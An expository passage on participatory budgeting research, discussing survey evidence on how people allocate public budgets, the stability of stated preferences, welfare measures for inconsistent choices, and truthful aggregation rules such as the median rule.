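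Participants also tended to allocate more to the first issue. They entered 40, 30, 30 more than five times as often as 30, 40, 30. The first issue was typically defence in the national version and education in the municipal one, so it may have been a real priority for many people. Its position on the screen may also have led people to give it more. A poll that varied the order of the issues could separate the two explanations.

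If a person enters only an approximate ideal budget, her choices can look inconsistent with a formula that she follows exactly. Suppose she has ℓ1 preferences and would settle on 42, 32, 26 after some thought, but enters 40, 30, 30. She then chooses between 50, 35, 15 and 35, 25, 40. Their gaps from the budget she entered add up to 30 and 20, so the predicted choice is 35, 25, 40. But their gaps from her considered ideal add up to 22 and 28, so she chooses 50, 35, 15, and her answer is counted as evidence against ℓ1.

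### National and municipal budgets

Amster and colleagues ran many of the polls in both a national and a municipal version, with different participants. The figures below are average rates across answers, not shares of people.

| Answers | National | Municipal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the mixture over the random budget (star-shaped utility) | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Chose the closer budget (single-peakedness) | 97.6% | 95.6% |
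| Agreed with peak-linearity | 78.3% | 92.0% |
| Spread a deviation over two years | 64.4% | 50.4% |

People moved towards their ideal about equally often in both versions, but agreement with peak-linearity was much higher for municipal budgets. This may be because more people had a fixed favourite among the municipal issues, which makes the peak-linearity test easier to pass. The poll about issues with equal ideal shares suggests that more people did have such a favourite.

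Amster and colleagues also report that, when they compared the KL divergence and ℓ2 models on three issues, most consistent participants followed the KL divergence in the national version but ℓ2 in the municipal one. The evidence for this change is weak. Only three of the 31 national participants matched the KL divergence on at least nine of ten questions, and none matched ℓ2 that often. Among all those who leaned towards either model, the split was 15 to 14. The study gives no municipal figures for this comparison.

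For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the study does report how many people leaned each way. In the national version, 18 of 31 people leaned towards ℓ2 and nine towards ℓ1. In the municipal version, ten of 34 leaned towards ℓ2 and twelve towards ℓ1. A difference this large between the shares leaning towards ℓ2 would arise by chance about once in 40 or 50 comparisons, but the study makes more than a dozen comparisons of this kind, so one such result is not very surprising.

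Amster and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to accept extreme trade-offs in municipal budgets because those budgets feel less critical. Even if they are right, this would not show that anyone's utility is unstable, because the national and municipal versions ask about different things. A person can have one settled view about defence and health and another about schools and cultural events. A test of framing would have to describe the same budgets in two ways, for instance as amounts and as changes from last year. The difference still gives a city reason to poll residents about its own budget instead of borrowing a model from national polls.

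### Asking in another way or on another day

Kerr and colleagues' 2002 New Zealand survey received 836 replies and measured preferences about public spending in several ways. In one task, 564 people successfully reallocated $30 billion among six areas. On average they cut pensions and income support by $2.8 billion, and added $1.0 billion for the environment, $0.9 billion for health and $0.5 billion for education. When choosing among packages, respondents also tended to favor more spending on health, education and the environment and to oppose more spending on income support.

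This agreement is between averages, so it does not show that individuals were consistent. If half the respondents favoured health in one task and education in the other, and the rest did the opposite, the averages would still match. Each person answered only one question about packages, but comparing that answer with their reallocation would be a simple check of consistency.

In a third task, respondents rated eleven environmental items on a scale from "spend far more" to "spend far less" and were told that total environmental spending could not change. On average, they wanted more spending on all eleven. The form did not make them balance the figures, and most did not do so themselves. Their answers therefore cannot be read as choices within a fixed budget, although they may still show which items people care about most.

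Kerr and colleagues also cite research by Simon Kemp that found a fairly low correlation between budget allocations and the benefits people see in them. The allocations appear to be the government's, since Kerr and colleagues take the finding as a reason to move public money from expensive services with low benefits to cheap ones with high benefits. If so, the weak correlation shows a difference between the government and the public, not a contradiction between people's spending choices and their values. Even within one person's answers, a weak correlation need not be a contradiction, because a service can be very valuable and cost little.

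The best test of stability is to ask the same people again, as American political scientists did with questions about policy. Philip Converse examined interviews with the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and concluded in 1964 that many of them had no real opinion on some issues, because their answers changed almost at random. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the changes, and that the opinions behind the answers were quite stable once he allowed for measurement error. Changed answers alone therefore cannot establish that preferences have changed.

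The budget polls did not follow people over time, but about 10% of participants took part in more than one, and the system gives each participant an identifier. The researchers could therefore compare the ideal budgets that one person entered on different occasions, where the issues were the same. Those who returned had all passed the attention checks, so they would probably look more stable than the public as a whole.

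### Judging welfare from imperfect choices

Economists have proposed ways to judge what is better for a person whose choices do not fit one utility function. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count A as better than B for her only if she never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is presented. If she chooses A under one description and B under another, they leave the two unranked.

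Their method can also deal with a cycle. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. Because she chose A when she could have had C, the method no longer counts C as better than A. It still ranks A above B and B above C, but it doesn't rank A against C. The method removes at least one link from any cycle this way, because she must pick something from the full list. The budget polls never offered the full list, so researchers could not apply this step to them. The method also yields fewer rankings the more a person's choices depend on presentation, and it may leave a city with no guidance on the budgets it most needs to compare.

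Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester instead look for the ranking that best fits a person's choices. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), they count, for each choice, how many available options a ranking places above the one she picked. They take the ranking with the lowest total as their guide to her welfare. When each choice is between two options, this total is the number of choices that contradict the ranking.

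When a person's choices among three budgets form a single cycle, three rankings each contradict one answer, so the method produces a tie. It works better with repeated questions. Suppose a person judges each pair ten times and picks A over B nine times, B over C nine times, and C over A six times. The ranking A, B, C contradicts eight of her 30 answers, and every other ranking contradicts at least 14. The method therefore ranks A above C, although she chose C more often when she compared the two.

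Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the idea that people have true preferences hidden by their mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they ask what would happen if a person had unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control. Suppose a resident favours schools more when they appear first on the list. Perfect reasoning would help her add up the figures and foresee the consequences, but it would not settle how much she should care about schools, and the order might still affect what appeals to her. If so, removing her mistakes would not make her preferences any less dependent on the order.

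This is a serious objection to treating the closest ranking as what the person really wants. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic method, which leaves options unranked when her choices conflict. But it applies again if researchers first discard some choices as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that she misunderstood the options, for example by misreading a figure. Conflict with her other choices is not by itself a good reason to discard a choice.

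Another approach is to estimate a common utility rather than each person's own. Dekker, Koster and Mouter (2024), in *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation*, analyse surveys in which citizens choose a set of public projects within a budget, and in some versions can also raise or lower taxes. The model assumes all respondents have the same basic tastes, although researchers can let these vary between groups, and adds a random term to each person's utility for each project. It then calculates which affordable set of projects has the highest expected total utility. Dekker and colleagues illustrate it with transport investments in Amsterdam.

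A random utility model can be used to estimate welfare even if no individual answers consistently, but the estimate depends on what the random term represents. Suppose a resident chooses a cycle path although the tastes she shares with other residents favour a tram. The random term belongs in the welfare calculation if it reflects her own needs, but if it reflects a mistake, including it counts a benefit she would not get.

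### Rules that need only weak assumptions

A city might avoid these problems by using a rule that works for any reasonable utility. With two issues, the median rule that Brandt and colleagues single out works as long as each resident's utility decreases as the budget moves away from their ideal in either direction. It works even if two residents with the same ideal have different utilities, for example because one minds a shortfall more and the other a surplus.

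The proof that no other continuous rule is truthful and proportional also doesn't use a utility formula. If one voter changes her report while the others stay fixed, the result moves through an unbroken range of figures, and a truthful rule must give her the figure in that range nearest her ideal. If her ideal is below the result, the result is the lowest figure she can reach, so reporting 0 would not change it. Likewise, a voter whose ideal is above the result could report 100 without changing it. Voters whose ideal equals the result require a further step. Once all the reports are 0 or 100, proportionality determines the result.

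Brandt and colleagues require continuity partly because people may be unsure of their exact ideal. Under the median rule, if every voter's figure is within 2.5 of their ideal, the result is within 2.5 of what it would be with exact figures, so rounding to multiples of 5 does little harm.

With three or more issues, no proportional rule is truthful for every star-shaped utility. Brandt and colleagues cite Zhou's theorem that, if voters may have any continuous and convex preferences, every truthful rule whose possible results do not all lie on one line lets a single voter dictate the result. The theorem holds even if preferences are limited to quadratic ones, a family that includes squared straight-line distance and versions of it in which gaps on different issues interact. Quadratic preferences with a single best budget are star-shaped, so a rule that is truthful for all star-shaped preferences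 must be truthful for them too. A proportional rule can give the whole sum to any issue, so its results do not all lie on one line. If it were truthful for these preferences, one voter would dictate the result, which a proportional rule cannot allow.

Taking the median on each issue separately does not solve the problem. Kim Border and James Jordan showed that truthful rules decide each issue separately in this way for certain star-shaped preferences when the amounts can vary freely, but a budget has a fixed total. If three voters want to divide 100 units as (60, 20, 20), (20, 60, 20) and (20, 20, 60), the median for each issue is 20, which leaves 40 units unspent.

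Weak assumptions can still rule out some bad results. Suppose one resident's ideal is 50, 30, 20, another's is 40, 40, 20, and a rule produces 30, 30, 40. Moving 10 from the third issue to the first gives 40, 30, 30, which is closer to both ideals on those two issues and overshoots neither. If both residents have single-peaked preferences, they would welcome the change, so a city can recommend it without knowing either resident's utility function. If one of them wanted more for the third issue and the other less, single-peakedness would not be enough to show that both prefer the change, and the city would have to ask them how they weigh the issues against each other.
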